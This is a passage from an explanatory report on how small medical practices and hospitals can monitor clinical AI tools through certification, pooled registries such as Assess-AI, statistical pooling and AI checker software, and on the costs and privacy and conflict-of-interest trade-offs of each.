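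In June 2026 the Joint Commission added a voluntary certification, and CHAI published detailed playbooks developed with more than 100 health care organizations. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* explains that the certification recognizes hospitals, critical access hospitals and health systems for how they govern, monitor and teach the use of AI. It does not certify AI products. According to the law firm Horty Springer (2026), applicants don't need Joint Commission accreditation, so a small hospital without it can apply. The program doesn't seem designed for very small providers, such as a three-doctor practice.

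Certification can help a small hospital identify what it lacks and give its managers a reason to pay for it, but it doesn't supply an analyst or more patients. A hospital could have a written policy, trained staff and a monitoring schedule, and still have too few sepsis cases to notice that its model misses half of them. The program is also too new for anyone to know whether certified hospitals catch more errors than others.

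### Pooled registries

A registry does provide data from more patients. The American College of Radiology (ACR) runs Assess-AI, which it calls the world's first AI quality registry. ACR (2026) lists a dozen uses that the registry covers, including detecting brain bleeds, blood clots in the lungs and neck fractures.

Suppose a hospital uses AI to check a scan for brain bleeds, and a radiologist writes a report on the same scan. Software removes identifying details from the AI's result and the radiologist's report, then sends both to the registry with information about the scan. A language model identifies from the report whether the radiologist found a bleed. The registry calculates how often the AI and the radiologists agree, tracks the rate over time and compares it with the rate at other sites. When the two disagree, the hospital can look up the case in its own records to find out why.

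This approach needs little extra work from radiologists because they write the reports anyway. Hospitals may also have the necessary connections. AHRA, an association of imaging managers, notes that thousands of facilities already send data to the ACR's older registries, such as one for mammograms. Those facilities could join Assess-AI fairly easily, but the figure is not a count of its current participants.

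However, agreement with radiologists can overstate the AI's accuracy, because radiologists who have seen its result may repeat its errors. If the AI is wrong on 10 percent of scans and radiologists repeat half of those errors, the registry would record 95 percent agreement even though the AI is right on only 90 percent of scans. The AI would appear most accurate at the sites with the most automation bias. The language model can also misread a report, especially one in which the radiologist was unsure. A registry could check for both problems by having experts reread a sample of scans without seeing the AI's result.

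Pooling can also improve the estimate for a single site. Statisticians combine the site's own result with the average of all sites:

Estimate = w × local result + (1 − w) × average of all sites

w = B / (B + L)

B is the variance in true performance between sites, and L is the variance in the local result due to chance. Suppose a model catches 80 percent of cases on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points between sites, but caught only 10 of the practice's last 20 cases. Then B is 0.01, L is about 0.008 and w is about 0.56, so the best estimate of the model's sensitivity at the practice is 63 percent. If the standard deviation between sites were only 3 points, the estimate would be 77 percent, and the practice's bad result would probably be mostly chance. The practice needs data from other sites to tell these situations apart. But the method pulls every result toward the average,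 so it can understate the problem at a practice whose patients really are unusual.

A registry for primary care would be harder to build. Radiologists report on a scan within hours or days, but the practice's risk score predicts hospitalizations over the next year. Some of these occur at hospitals that don't share records with the practice. Insurers know about most of them because they pay for them. A registry could combine insurers' claims with scores from the EHR company, but both would have to cooperate.

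### Software that checks other software

A second AI system can check the output of the first, as the language model in Assess-AI does to a limited extent. Falling prices have made this affordable for almost any deployer. If checking a draft against the patient's chart cost five cents, the three-doctor practice could check all 15,600 of its yearly drafts for $780 a year. The software would also open the chart every time, which a hurried doctor may not do.

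The benefit depends on whether the checker catches errors that the doctors miss. In the earlier example, 15 of the practice's 300 weekly drafts were wrong, and about 10 of those went out to patients. Suppose a checker catches half of all errors. If its misses are unrelated to the doctors', about 5 faulty drafts still go out. But if it mostly catches obvious errors that the doctors also notice, and only 30 percent of the errors they miss, about 7 still go out.

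The checker may also share the blind spots of the system that wrote the draft. Two copies of one model are likely to misunderstand a message in the same way, and models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text. Even a very different model can't detect a drug interaction if the second drug is missing from the chart. In Fox and colleagues' tests, checkers failed to flag most of the notes with omissions. Newer models may do better, but a practice shouldn't assume so without a test on planted errors. A network or registry could run that test once for all its members.

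Someone also has to act on the warnings. If the checker wrongly flags 10 percent of sound drafts, the practice will get about 36 warnings a week, of which only 7 or 8 are correct. At a minute each, reviewing them would take just over half an hour, which is probably worth the time. The greater danger is that doctors get used to false alarms and dismiss the real ones too. The software could hold back a draft until a doctor has dealt with the warning, but she could still dismiss the warning without opening the chart.

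Checkers are less useful for the risk score, since a second model can't determine who will be hospitalized next year either. It could detect that the scores have shifted since the last update, or flag a frail patient whose score is surprisingly low. A person would then have to decide whether to keep using the score.

### What small deployers give up

An independent practice may have good reasons not to share its data with the nearest health system. The system may compete for the practice's patients, and the data would show how many patients the practice has and where it refers them. CMS seems aware of this danger, since it warns in its notice against affiliations that serve only to send more referrals to the larger partner.

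Advisers can have a commercial interest too. Duke co-leads the Health AI Partnership and also licenses Scout, an AI platform that searches and summarizes patient records, to other health systems, according to DIHI (2026). CHAI has nearly 3,000 member organizations, including technology companies and start-ups. NACHC is working on AI with eClinicalWorks, whose software supports 850 health centers. These ties don't show that the advice is biased, and people who build AI often know best how it fails, but a clinic should know what its adviser sells. A network that is controlled by its members and sells no AI has less of a conflict of interest.

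Oversight duties could also push practices to sell. If only large systems can meet them, a doctor near retirement may decide that staying independent isn't worth the trouble. Patients may then have fewer choices and pay more. CMS advises that affiliations under its program should not depend on or influence who owns a practice, but this advice doesn't prevent a private sale. Lawmakers could reduce the pressure by accepting a registry's or network's monitoring in place of the practice's own.

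Privacy is harder to protect in small towns, where removing names may not hide the identity of the only 90-year-old with a rare disease. Details such as age and ethnicity can make a patient recognizable, but analysts need them to find out whether a model fails for a particular group. Joint Commission and CHAI recommend contracts that limit how partners use the data, forbid them to re-identify patients and allow audits. Where possible, a practice could keep the records and send only totals, such as how many patients over 75 went to the hospital and how many of those the score had flagged. Very small totals can still identify someone, so the registry would have to combine them with other practices' totals before sharing them.

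A distant analyst also lacks local knowledge. FAS's *Making Rural Communities Visible in Artificial Intelligence Through Rural Proofing* warns that AI can deepen existing disparities when it overlooks rural conditions, and a distant analyst can overlook them too. The analyst may see that a score misses more patients in one county without knowing that the county's only lab has closed, or that patients without a car wait until they need an ambulance. Assess-AI sensibly finds mismatches centrally and leaves the site to investigate them.

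Every site therefore still needs someone who reads the results, looks into the surprising ones and can stop the tool. In the three-doctor practice, this would probably be one of the doctors. If this took her two hours a month, she would spend 24 hours a year on it, compared with the 750 the practice would need to audit ten models by itself.
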